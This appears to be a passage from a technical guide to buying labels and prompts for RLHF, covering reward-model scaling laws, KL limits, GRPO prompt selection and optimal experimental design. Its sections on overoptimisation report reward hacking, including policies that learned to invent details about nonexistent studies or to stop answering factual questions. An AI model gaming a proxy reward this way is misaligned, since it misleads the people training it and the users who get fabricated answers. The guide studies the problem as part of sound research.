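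Aouad and colleagues also construct a policy that comes close to the ceiling. The team compares every pair within a fixed set of about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers, which for 10,000 labels means 141 answers. If the labels are exact, they rank the whole set. When the prompt arrives, the policy takes a random sample of about $e^K$ suitable answers from the set, or all of them if there are fewer, and picks the highest-ranked. Picking one of $s$ equally likely answers costs at most $\log s$ nats, so the policy stays within its limit, and the best of $s$ Gaussian draws is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log s}$ above the mean when $s$ is large. The gain therefore approaches:

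$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$$

Since $\log\sqrt{M}$ is half of $\log M$, this falls short of the ceiling by a factor of at most about $\sqrt{2}$ when there are many labels. If the labels are noisy and follow the Bradley-Terry model, the policy can rank answers by the share of comparisons they win, and the loss from wrong labels shrinks as $M$ grows.

The theorem predicts that true reward levels off as the KL limit is loosened. In the construction, the proxy's score for each answer is the best possible estimate of its reward given the labels, so loosening the limit can waste effort but cannot lower true reward. Real reward models, however, give some unfamiliar answers high scores that the labels don't justify, and optimising for those scores lowers true reward. At $K \approx \log(pM)$, further optimisation therefore stops helping in theory and may start to hurt in practice.

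### Testing the law on language models

Aouad and colleagues took 1,000 real users' prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots. They used Qwen3-4B-Instruct to generate 600 answers to each, which made 300 pairs per prompt. A 70-billion-parameter reward model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, supplied all the labels instead of people. The team trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

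To test each proxy, they drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-$N$ reached at any $N$ up to 8,192. They also tried exponential tilting, which approximates the ideal policy under a KL penalty by giving each answer a weight that grows exponentially with its proxy score. In some runs they sampled noisy labels from the Bradley-Terry model, and 33.6% of these disagreed with the gold model's ranking.

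They fitted the peak reward with $a + b\,f(M)$ for four choices of $f$. The table gives $R^2$, the share of variation each fit explains, for four of the ten settings.

| Proxy | Labels | Method | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Exact | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
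| 4B | Exact | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The gains clearly don't grow in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, because they flatten much sooner. The evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$ is much weaker. With noisy labels and the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fits slightly better. A paired test did not distinguish the two in any of the four 0.6B settings or in one of the 1.7B settings, but it favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$ for both larger proxies with exact labels.

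The experiment is good evidence that gains grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of labels, but weak evidence for the square root, because it covers too narrow a range of $\log M$. As $M$ goes from 600 to 300,000, $\log M$ only goes from 6.4 to 12.6. Over that range, a straight line in $\log M$ would fit a perfect $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve with an $R^2$ of about 0.998.

### What more labels are worth

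With $p$ and the constants set aside, the law makes the marginal value of labels easy to work out. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 labels multiplies the gain by:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log 100{,}000}{\log 10{,}000}} = \sqrt{\frac{11.51}{9.21}} \approx 1.12$$

At $0.67 per label, the extra 90,000 labels cost $60,300 and raise the predicted gain by 12%. Doubling from 10,000 to 20,000 labels costs $6,700 and raises it by 3.7%. To double the gain, a team would have to quadruple $\log M$, which means buying $10^{16}$ labels. Under the $\log M$ form, which fits almost equally well, the tenfold increase in labels would raise the gain by 25% instead of 12%.

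Setting $p$ aside also matters. The table uses the full ceiling, with a KL limit loose enough not to bind.

| $p$ | Ceiling with 10,000 labels | Ceiling with 100,000 labels | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.45\sigma$ | $4.94\sigma$ | 11% |
| 0.01 | $3.26\sigma$ | $3.90\sigma$ | 20% |
| 0.001 | $2.47\sigma$ | $3.26\sigma$ | 32% |
| 0.0001 | $1.48\sigma$ | $2.47\sigma$ | 67% |

Returns from additional labels diminish sooner on a narrow task, where most labels are relevant to every prompt, than for a general assistant. Nobody knows $p$ for a real project, so the 12% is best read as the figure for a narrow task. The fitted curves also include an intercept $a$, so even if the square root is correct, real gains need not be proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$.

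Under this law, one more label adds gain in proportion to $1/(M\sqrt{\log M})$, which is close to $1/M$. By the equal-gain rule, if the price of a label doubles and a dollar spent elsewhere adds as much gain as before, the team should buy roughly half as many labels and spend about the same amount on them.

Other experiments also found that accuracy grows slowly with more labels. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, each doubling of the number of human comparisons, between 8,000 and 64,000, raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. Doubling the size of the reward model raised it by about 1.8 points, and costs far less than doubling a large set of human labels. *WorldPM* (2025) used much more data, about 15 million pairs built from users' votes on the forum site StackExchange. More data steadily improved the reward models' ability to spot answers that were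 off topic or had factual errors. But it didn't improve their predictions of which chatbot answers ordinary users prefer, at any model size from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Forum votes are not the same as commissioned labels, but the result suggests that a team buying labels for matters of taste may reach a point where more labels don't help.

More labels also make a fixed amount of optimisation safer. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of the rise in a proxy reward model's score that had no matching rise in gold reward, using two open reward models for the gold scores. With best-of-64 sampling, that share was 42% for proxies trained on 5,000 preference pairs, 25% for 20,000 and 17% for 80,000.

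### Setting the KL limit from the number of labels

The rule $K \approx \log(pM)$ can't give an absolute value for $K$. With 10,000 labels and $p = 1$, the ceiling stops rising at 9.9 nats, or best-of-54,000, while the construction that comes close to the ceiling stops improving at 4.95 nats, or about best-of-380. A realistic $p$ would lower both figures by an unknown amount. The fits concern the height of the peak, not the $N$ at which it occurs, so they don't test the rule for $K$ directly.

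The theory is more useful for adjusting a limit that a team has already measured. Ten times as many labels should support 1.15 to 2.3 more nats of KL divergence, because the label term grows with $\log\sqrt{M}$ in the construction and with $\log M$ in the ceiling. For best-of-N, where $K_N$ is close to $\log N - 1$, the team could therefore multiply $N$ by 3.2 to 10.

Suppose a team has bought its first 5,000 labels and trained a reward model on them. For each of 200 new prompts, it uses the model to pick the best of $N$ answers, with $N$ set to 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024, and asks people to compare each pick with an ordinary answer from the same policy. That takes 1,000 judgements, or $670 at $0.67 each. If people like the picks best at $N = 64$ (3.2 nats), the team can expect the best $N$ to lie between about 200 and 640 once it has 50,000 labels, and should then repeat the test over that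 range. With 200 judgements at each $N$, the win rates have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, which is enough to detect a collapse but not to find the exact peak.

If the win rate is already falling at $N = 16$, the team needs better or more labels before it needs a stronger optimiser. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) reports an example from simulated robots. When the scorer was trained on 500 synthetic preference pairs, taking its top choice of 16 candidate actions did worse than taking one at random. With 2,000 pairs, its top choice did better than a random action at every $N$ tested.

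Accuracy on held-out labels, the usual check on a reward model, gives little warning of this. Another of Bakshi and Bose's scorers, trained on 500 synthetic labels for opening a drawer, agreed with 88% of held-out labels. But its scores for the plans the robot was choosing between had a correlation of only 0.07 with the plans' true value. Bakshi and Bose recommend checking a scorer on the optimiser's proposals, and used 100 ranked pairs to do so. For a language model, that would mean asking people to compare 100 or so pairs of high-scoring answers and counting how often the reward model agrees. These people should not be the ones who supplied the training labels, since annotators can't reveal a bias that the reward model learned from them.

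A KL limit measured with best-of-N does not carry over to a trained policy. Gao and colleagues found that PPO needs far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same reward, so a limit of 3 nats would stop it much too early. The two methods looked more alike at equal proxy scores. A team could therefore note the proxy score at which best-of-N peaks and start checking PPO's answers around there, although PPO went on to a higher peak in these experiments. Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty had about the same effect on true reward as stopping early, so a team can save several versions of the policy during one run and let people choose between them, instead of training once for each penalty.

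### Where the law may fail

The law assumes that the team fixes its comparisons in advance, without knowing anything about the rewards. The team can do better by choosing each comparison based on the results of earlier ones. If the labels are exact and every answer suits the prompt, a knockout tournament of 10,000 comparisons finds the best of 10,001 answers, whereas the construction with fixed pairs ranks only 141.

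The experiment used 300 comparisons per prompt, so 600 labels covered two prompts and 10,000 covered about 33. In practice, a team would normally spread 10,000 labels over thousands of prompts. The measured curve therefore partly reflects the effect of adding new prompts, and a team whose prompts are already varied might see its gains flatten earlier.

The square root comes from the Gaussian assumption. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the best of $n$ draws as growing like $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$, where $\theta$ is 2 for Gaussian tails and 1 for exponential tails, which have more extreme values. Exponential tails would therefore produce growth in $\log M$, but they are probably not why $\log M$ fits well. Aouad and colleagues checked the gold rewards on four prompts and found that they were not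 Gaussian, but the longer tail was on the side of bad answers. The narrow range of $\log M$ seems enough to explain the fit.

Heavy-tailed errors in the reward model would be more serious. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a policy can then earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence, without giving better answers than before. It only needs to produce an answer that the reward model hugely overrates on very rare occasions. No KL limit would prevent this, however many labels were used to train the reward model. The two open reward models they examined appeared to have light tails, so the result is a reason to inspect the highest-scoring answers rather than to abandon KL limits.

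Labels from the gold model, which simulates a human judge, are more coherent than real ones, but no cleaner. If 33.6% of the noisy labels are wrong, two independent sets of them would agree on between 55% and 66% of pairs, which is below the 72.6% agreement among OpenAI's contractors. But this noise is random, so averaging removes it. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that annotators share, such as a liking for long answers, and more labels only teach the reward model that bias more precisely. The gold model also fails to detect some faults that people care about, as every reward model does.

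Finally, this experiment didn't involve training a policy. Best-of-N and tilting can only choose among answers that the original model wrote, and with 8,192 answers best-of-N can't go beyond about 8 nats. A trained policy can go much further and learn to write things that the original model hardly ever would. Wang, Du and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train policies to as much as 64 nats. Under a KL penalty, gold reward plateaued while the proxy score kept rising. By the end, 41 to 66% of the proxy's gain was not matched by a gain in gold reward.

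The policies had learned to produce whatever each reward model scored highly. Those trained against one proxy invented details about nonexistent studies, novels and companies on 97 to 100% of test questions. Those trained against another mostly stopped answering factual questions and instead explained how to look up the answer. A team that sees habits like these should buy labels on prompts that expose them, since another 10,000 ordinary comparisons may contain hardly any such prompts.

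## Prompts for policy optimisation

Better labels improve the scores that a policy trains on, but the policy also needs prompts to answer. How much these prompts cost depends on how the team scores the answers.

| Method | What each prompt needs before training |
|---|---|
| Policy optimisation with a reward model | Collecting and filtering, but no label |
| Policy optimisation with automatic checks | A verified answer, a set of tests or a scoring rubric |
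| DPO | A preference label, which the team buys together with the prompt |

A team that optimises a policy against a reward model can get prompts almost for free if it already has users, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. It still has to remove duplicates and private information, but most of the spending at this stage is on computing. DPO trains directly on the preference data, so it doesn't need a separate set of prompts.

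Prompts become expensive when responses are checked automatically. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025), which extends such checks beyond mathematics and programming, assumes that an expert has written a reference answer for every prompt. If writing one takes ten minutes, each prompt costs $15, the same as a demonstration that takes ten minutes. A reference answer can be quicker to write than a demonstration because it doesn't have to show the working.

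### Prompts that give no signal

Some of these prompts provide no training signal, because GRPO calculates advantages from differences in reward within a group of answers. Suppose a team buys three prompts with verified answers, and the policy writes eight answers to each. A right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0.

| Prompt | Right answers | Average reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
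|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | None to score |
| Middling | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | -0.58 |
| Too hard | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | None to score | 0 |

On both the easy prompt and the one that is too hard, every answer earns exactly the average reward for that prompt. (Software usually adds a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The team has paid for three prompts with verified answers, at $15 per prompt, and generated 24 solutions. The model learns only from the eight solutions to the middling prompt, so the team has spent $45 to get one useful prompt.

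If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ answers contains both right and wrong ones is:

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

| Chance of solving the prompt | 4 answers | 8 answers | 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 10% or 90% | 34% | 57% | 81% |
| 1% or 99% | 4% | 8% | 15% |

Larger groups make some of the difficult prompts usable, but every extra answer takes more compute. Groups that mix right and wrong answers also differ in how strongly they change the model. If a fraction $f$ of the answers is right, the average size of the advantages is $2\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, which is largest when half are right. This is why many methods for selecting prompts aim for a pass rate of 50%.

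A reward model rarely gives two answers exactly the same score, so almost every group of answers produces a training signal. If four answers score 1.50 and four score 1.51, their advantages are the same size as if four had scored 0 and four had scored 3. GRPO therefore makes full-sized updates even when the score differences are mostly noise.

### How many prompts help when a reward model scores them

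The older evidence suggests that gains flatten early. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, collected more than 200,000 prompts and trained a 9-billion-parameter model on them with PPO. They trained their reward models on preference labels and, for reasoning tasks, on labels marking answers right or wrong. The reward rose throughout training, but scores on most reasoning tests rose quickly and then barely moved. Hou and colleagues recommend a moderate number of good prompts for the policy and as much varied data as possible for the reward model.

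They also varied the number of answers per prompt from 1 to 16. Increasing it from one to four produced most of the gain. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average score on five tests was 50.7 before PPO, 53.5 with four answers per prompt and 53.6 with sixteen.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, which compared several ways of improving preference training. Better preference data helped most, improving instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%. The choice of algorithm came next, followed by better reward models and then additional unlabelled prompts. A team using a reward model should therefore rarely take money from preference labels to buy more ordinary prompts.

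### Training on one prompt, or a few

Policy optimisation can work with very few prompts when answers are checked automatically. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single mathematics problem. The model's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on 1,209 problems.

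One of the problems that worked well was to find the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail. The untrained model answered 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8% of attempts and 12.8, the answer marked correct, in 6.3%, although 12.7 is more accurate. The method reduces the annotation needed but not the computing, since each training step used 128 copies of the problem with eight answers to each, or about two million answers over 2,000 steps.

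Much of the gain came from formatting. Training on the sail problem raised MATH500 accuracy to 65.4% even when the team rewarded any answer the checker could read, right or wrong. Rewarding correct answers raised it to 72.8%, so about four fifths of the improvement didn't depend on correctness.

The benefit of one prompt also varied between models. The table shows average scores on six mathematics tests.

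| Model | Before | 1 prompt | 4 prompts | 16 prompts | 1,209 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0 | 15.0 | 16.5 | 21.0 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 44.3 | 46.8 | 47.9 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 | Not tested | 19.8 |

The Qwen2.5-Math models, which had already trained on a great deal of mathematics, are an unreliable test bed. *Prompt replay* (2026) reports that they can improve even when the rewards are spurious, which can invalidate comparisons between training methods.

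Reference answers need to be checked carefully even when the set of prompts is small. A plausible mistake can do more harm than an answer that never earns any reward. When Wang, Yang and colleagues changed the sail problem's reference answer to 4, a wrong answer that the model sometimes gave, accuracy on MATH500 reached only 57.0%. It reached 64.4% when they used 929725, an absurd answer that the model never produced.

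Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tested when a small set of prompts is enough. They trained Qwen and Llama models on 8, 32, 64, 512 or 2,048 prompts with known answers, keeping only prompts that the model had solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts. The number of prompts hardly mattered for Qwen on mathematics and science. Llama needed at least 512 to improve much on new problems. On graph puzzles, which were probably rare in its pre-training text, Qwen also benefited from more prompts.

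If the training reward rises quickly while accuracy on held-out problems stalls, a team probably needs more prompts. When trained on eight mathematics prompts, Qwen2.5-1.5B took 170 steps to approach its highest training reward and had gained 32.1 points on MATH-500 by then. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct took only 55 steps and gained 10.8 points. It was memorising answers, often with reasoning that didn't support them.

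Demonstrations can also reduce the number of prompts a model needs. Rahman and colleagues found that a Llama base model could generalise from a small set of prompts if they trained it on demonstrations with full reasoning before policy optimisation, but not if the demonstrations gave only the final solutions to the same problems. A team whose model memorises its prompts may therefore do better to buy some worked solutions than another thousand reference answers.

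### Buying new prompts or reusing old ones

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics problems with known answers. The share of held-out problems that a model got wrong followed a power law:

$$L \propto D^{-k(N)}, \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

Here $D$ is the amount of training data, $N$ is the size of the model, and $K_{\max}$ is the limit the exponent approaches as models grow. One fit for the base models gives $K_{\max} = 0.135$ and $N_0 = 11.5$ billion parameters. With these values, doubling the data cuts the error rate by about 3.5% for a 7-billion-parameter model and about 8% for a 72-billion-parameter one. These are relative cuts, so an error rate of 50% would fall to about 48% or 46%.

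But doubling the data also doubled the training. To separate the two effects, Tan and colleagues kept the total amount of training fixed and repeated smaller sets of problems more often. Using each problem up to 25 times did no significant harm, but 100 times caused overfitting. Most of the benefit attributed to more data therefore came from more training, which doesn't require new prompts.

Suppose a team plans 300 steps with 64 prompts per step, or 19,200 uses of a prompt. Buying a new $15 prompt for each use would cost $288,000. If the team uses each prompt 25 times, it needs only 768, which cost $11,520. If only 60% of the prompts it buys are neither too easy nor too hard, it has to buy 1,280 for $19,200. But nobody has shown that 25 is a universal limit. In these experiments, using each problem more often also meant having fewer problems, so the overfitting could have come from the repetition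 or from the smaller set of problems.

A larger group can also get more out of each prompt. Tan and colleagues tried 4, 8, 16 and 32 answers per prompt on 7-billion-parameter models, and 32 gave the lowest error for a given number of problems. When they compared group sizes at equal compute, small groups did better at low compute budgets and large groups did better at high ones. So a team with expensive reference answers should use larger groups than a team with plenty of cheap prompts.

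More prompts don't always help. Qi and colleagues varied the number of reinforcement learning examples for their 1-billion-parameter model from 0 to 400,000, making eight passes through each set. Performance dropped sharply at 350,000 and 400,000 because the model's answers had grown too long for its context window. In a separate test, they divided 100,000 examples between SFT and reinforcement learning. Giving more to SFT worked best on tasks like those in training, while giving more to reinforcement learning worked best on unfamiliar ones.

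Buying more varied prompts is more useful than just buying more of them. Tan and colleagues found that training on mathematics improved results on other mathematics tests, but had little effect on programming and science and made some larger models worse at logic puzzles. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) says that a small set can be enough when the base model already has the skill, but that covering several domains takes a larger one. For a general assistant, 500 prompts in each of ten areas are probably a better purchase than 5,000 in one.

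### Choosing prompts by pass rate

The simplest filter removes prompts that the model always or never solves. *AM-Thinking-v1* (2025), the report on a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, applies this rule to mathematics and programming prompts after SFT. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests narrower bands, such as pass rates between 20% and 80%, and updates the selection during training.

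In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) go further and recommend the hardest prompts. They sampled five answers to each of GSM8K's 7,473 training problems, ranked the problems by pass rate, and trained models on a tenth of them. The table shows the accuracy gains in percentage points.

| Model | Easiest tenth | Middle tenth | Hardest tenth | Random tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
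| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 34.2 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 |

For Qwen3-4B, only 3.7% of training steps on the easiest problems produced a mixed group, compared with 34.1% on the hardest, which explains why the easy problems were such poor value. But training on the hardest tenth beat training on a random tenth by only 1 to 5 points, and Pikus and colleagues needed the answers to all 7,473 problems to identify the hardest ones. At $15 each, those answers would cost about $112,000, and answers to a random tenth about $11,200.

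The gap was wider for the two Qwen models on a puzzle about tracking shuffled objects, but a tenth of that training set was only about 12 prompts. The claim that hard prompts also prepare a model for harder tests has even weaker support, because it rests on one extra question solved out of 15 in a mathematics competition.

"Hard" is also relative to the pool. GSM8K contains school problems that these models could often solve, so even its hardest tenth included many they could solve. The models might produce no right answers on the hardest tenth of a set of research problems.

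*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) complicates the explanation based on mixed groups. It tests a filter that predicts the model's chance of solving each candidate prompt and keeps the prompts closest to a target chance. The filter increased the share of mixed groups by 8 to 19 points in every setting, but improved the model only where the candidates' average predicted success was below 50%. In those settings, aiming for 50% made the training prompts easier. Where the candidates were already easy, choosing harder ones didn't help, which seems to contradict Pikus and colleagues.

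The difference may be that Pikus and colleagues trained on a small fixed set, which soon stops being useful if its prompts are easy, while the filter chose from a larger pool. In any case, the share of mixed groups can't fully explain how much a model improves. On Qwen3-0.6B, aiming for 85% predicted success gave about the same share of mixed groups as using no filter, yet improved the model as much as aiming for 50%.

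Mixing prompts of different difficulties is a reasonable hedge. *Learning from Less* (2026) reports that mixed-difficulty prompts were up to five times as sample-efficient as single-difficulty prompts on counting problems, with training limited to 300 steps.

Selecting prompts carefully may also save computing without producing a better final model. In *Prompt replay*, reusing prompts with pass rates near 50% sped up early progress, but training without this method eventually caught up. Pass rates also go out of date as the model improves. *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) reports that many prompts that looked useful from their past results had become too easy when rechecked.

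### Choosing prompts before paying for their answers

A pass rate requires a known answer, so filtering by pass rate can save training costs but not the cost of the answers it needs. *Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026) addresses this with a method called PivotTrace, which estimates the model's uncertainty from a single unmarked solution:

1. The model solves each problem once. PivotTrace counts the points in the solution that later text keeps referring back to, because these often mark places where the model abandoned one line of reasoning for another.
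2. The team buys answers for a small sample of problems to find out how this count relates to accuracy.
3. The team discards the problems with the lowest counts, since the model probably solves them already. It buys answers for those with the highest counts. For those in between, it trains the model to agree with the most common of its own answers.

Models trained this way did better than models trained with answers to every problem, although they needed answers to only 29.3% of the problems. Training was also 2.75 times as fast. When the team instead chose problems to label at random, the model was already answering more than 67% of them consistently and correctly.

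The method's weakness is that it treats the problems with the lowest chance of success as the most valuable. The model will never solve some of these, and those give GRPO nothing to learn from. A team could first buy answers to a few dozen of the most uncertain problems and check how often the model gets any of them right.

If the model almost never answers the prompts correctly, demonstrations may be a better use of the budget. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) describes a method that combines reinforcement learning with as few as 128 randomly chosen demonstrations, whose influence fades as training proceeds. The demonstrations give the model something to learn from when all its own answers are wrong.

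### When the prompts don't match the reward model

A reward model can score an answer to any prompt, including kinds of prompt for which nobody compared answers. Suppose its labels came from casual conversations, where people preferred friendly, well-organised answers. On arithmetic prompts it may score a tidy wrong solution above a messy right one, and the policy will then become tidier without becoming more accurate.

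Matching the prompts to the target task therefore helps only if the reward model can judge that task. A larger reward model may not be enough. Ivison and colleagues found that larger reward models improved mathematics results by up to 5% but improved other categories only marginally.

Labels on more varied prompts can also help. Hou and colleagues trained reward models on up to 11,000 mathematics questions with up to 40 solutions each. A dataset of 55,000 solutions could contain five solutions to every question or 40 to an eighth of them. For datasets of the same size, including more questions worked better than including more solutions per question. The $\sqrt{\log M}$ law also allows for mismatch, since a low $p$ means few labels help with a new prompt.

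Before training the policy, a team can test how well the reward model works on the planned prompts. It samples two answers to each of 200 of these prompts, asks people which is better, and counts how often the reward model scores that answer higher. At $0.67 per label, this costs $134, and the standard error is about three percentage points. If the reward model matches 72% of human judgements on its original kind of prompt but only 55% on the new kind, the team should leave the new prompts out until it has bought preference labels for them. If the answers are easy to verify, it can use an automatic check instead.

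## Which comparisons to label: experimental-design theory

A team that has decided how many preference labels to buy still has to choose which pairs to label. Extra answers from a model cost almost nothing, so there are usually far more pairs than the team can afford to label. Eight answers to each of 5,000 prompts make 140,000 pairs, which would cost $93,800 at $0.67 per label. A team that can afford only 5,000 labels could pick pairs at random or use active selection, which means choosing pairs by how informative their labels are likely to be. Experimental design, the branch of statistics that studies which measurements to take, defines "informative" precisely.

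### The information in one comparison

Most of the theory assumes that reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features:

$$r(x,y) = w^\top f(x,y)$$

Here $f(x,y)$ is a list of numbers describing answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $w$ is the list of coefficients we estimate from the labels. For the bear stories, the features might be length and humour. For a real reward model, they are the inputs to its final layer. LLaMA 7B has 4,096 of them, according to the survey by Liu and colleagues.

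Let $z = f(x,y_1) - f(x,y_2)$ be the difference between the two answers' features. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the annotator prefers $y_1$ with probability $p = \sigma(w^\top z)$. Let $a$ be 1 if the annotator picks $y_1$ and 0 otherwise. The log-probability of the label is $a\log p + (1-a)\log(1-p)$. The slope of $p$ with respect to $w$ is $p(1-p)z$, so the slope of the log-probability is $(a-p)z$.

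The Fisher information is the average of this slope multiplied by its own transpose. It measures how well one label separates the true coefficients from slightly different ones. The average of $(a-p)^2$ is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, $p(1-p)$, which gives:

$$I(z) = p(1-p)\,zz^\top$$

The weight $p(1-p)$ shrinks as the winner becomes more predictable.

| Reward gap | Chance that the better answer wins | Weight $p(1-p)$ | Labels worth one label at a tie, for the same $z$ |
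|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 14 |

The information from a label depends on $z$ as well as on how close the call is, so the best pairs differ a lot in their features but still leave some doubt about the winner. Two nearly identical stories are about equally likely to win, but labelling them provides almost no information because $z$ is close to zero. If a pair differs in only one feature, making the difference larger increases both $z$ and the reward gap. The information peaks at a gap of about 2.4, where the better answer wins 92% of the time.

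### D-, A- and G-optimal designs

Information from independent labels adds up, so a set of labels has the information matrix $M = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,z_i z_i^\top$. With many labels, the covariance matrix of the estimated coefficients is approximately $M^{-1}$. The standard error of each coefficient is the square root of its diagonal entry in that covariance matrix.

Suppose there are two features and a team can buy 100 labels. Each pair differs by one unit in a single feature, and the labeler is equally likely to choose either option, so each label adds 0.25 to the information about its feature. An even split gives each feature 12.5 units of information and a standard error of $1/\sqrt{12.5} = 0.28$. A 90/10 split gives 22.5 and 2.5 units.

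| Labels on each feature | Standard error, feature 1 | Standard error, feature 2 | $\det M$ | Sum of variances | Larger variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 156 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 90 and 10 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 56 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

The last three columns correspond to the usual ways of reducing a matrix to one number:

- A D-optimal design maximises $\det M$. This minimises the volume of the region in which the true coefficients plausibly lie.
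- An A-optimal design minimises the trace of $M^{-1}$, which is the sum of the coefficients' variances.
- A G-optimal design minimises the largest value of $z^\top M^{-1} z$ among the candidate pairs. This is the variance of the predicted reward gap for the pair about which the team knows least.

The even split is best by all three criteria here, but the best split can differ between them. Suppose pairs that differ in the second feature have a reward gap of 2, so each label on them adds only 0.105.

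| Design | Labels on feature 1 | Labels on feature 2 | Standard error, feature 1 | Standard error, feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-optimal | 50 | 50 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| A-optimal | 39 | 61 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| G-optimal | 30 | 70 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

D-optimality has the practical advantage that the choice of units doesn't affect which design is best. Measuring length in words instead of pages multiplies every design's determinant by the same factor, but it can change which design is A-optimal. D-optimality therefore suits language models, whose internal features have no natural units.

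Pairs can also differ in several features at once. If the longer story is always the funnier one, every $z$ is $(1,1)$ and the determinant is zero. A hundred labels can then estimate the sum of the two coefficients but not either one alone. This is the confounding Raschka warns about. If the longer story is funnier in 50 pairs and less funny in the other 50, both standard errors are 0.20, compared with 0.28 when each pair differs in only one feature. The errors are smaller because every label now provides information about both coefficients.

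To build a D-optimal set one label at a time, a team can use the identity:

$$\det\big(M + p(1-p)zz^\top\big) = \det(M)\,\big(1 + p(1-p)\,z^\top M^{-1} z\big)$$

The best pair to label next has the largest $p(1-p)\,z^\top M^{-1}z$, where $p(1-p)$ is the weight of its label and $z^\top M^{-1}z$ is the uncertainty about its reward gap. After the 90/10 split, one more label on the second feature raises the determinant by 10%, compared with 1.1% for the first. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) uses a greedy rule of this kind without the weight. The rule achieves at least 63% of the largest possible increase in the logarithm of the determinant.

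### When random sampling fails

*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which choosing prompts uniformly at random performs very poorly. There are 100,000 prompts with two answers each, and the budget is 1,000 labels. On 99,999 of the prompts $z$ is $(1,0)$, and on the remaining one it is $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. The true coefficients are $11.5 \times (1, \sqrt3)$, so the first answer is better by 11.5 points on every prompt.

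With at least 98% probability, random sampling misses the odd prompt and every annotator picks the better answer. The labels then contain no evidence about the second feature. Among coefficient vectors no longer than the true one, $(23, 0)$ fits the labels best. It ranks the answers correctly for every ordinary prompt but predicts a gap of $-11.5$ for the odd one, so the policy picks the wrong answer there and loses 11.5 points.

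Active selection would avoid this mistake, because the team knows the features before it buys any labels. The odd prompt is the only one that involves the second feature, so a rule that selects for uncertainty would choose it almost immediately. One correct label on it would be enough to fix the estimate.

The result depends heavily on Das and colleagues' choice to measure failure by the loss on the single worst prompt. Averaged over all prompts, random sampling loses about 0.0001 points. That is negligible for most products, but it might not be if the worst prompt represented a rare medical emergency.

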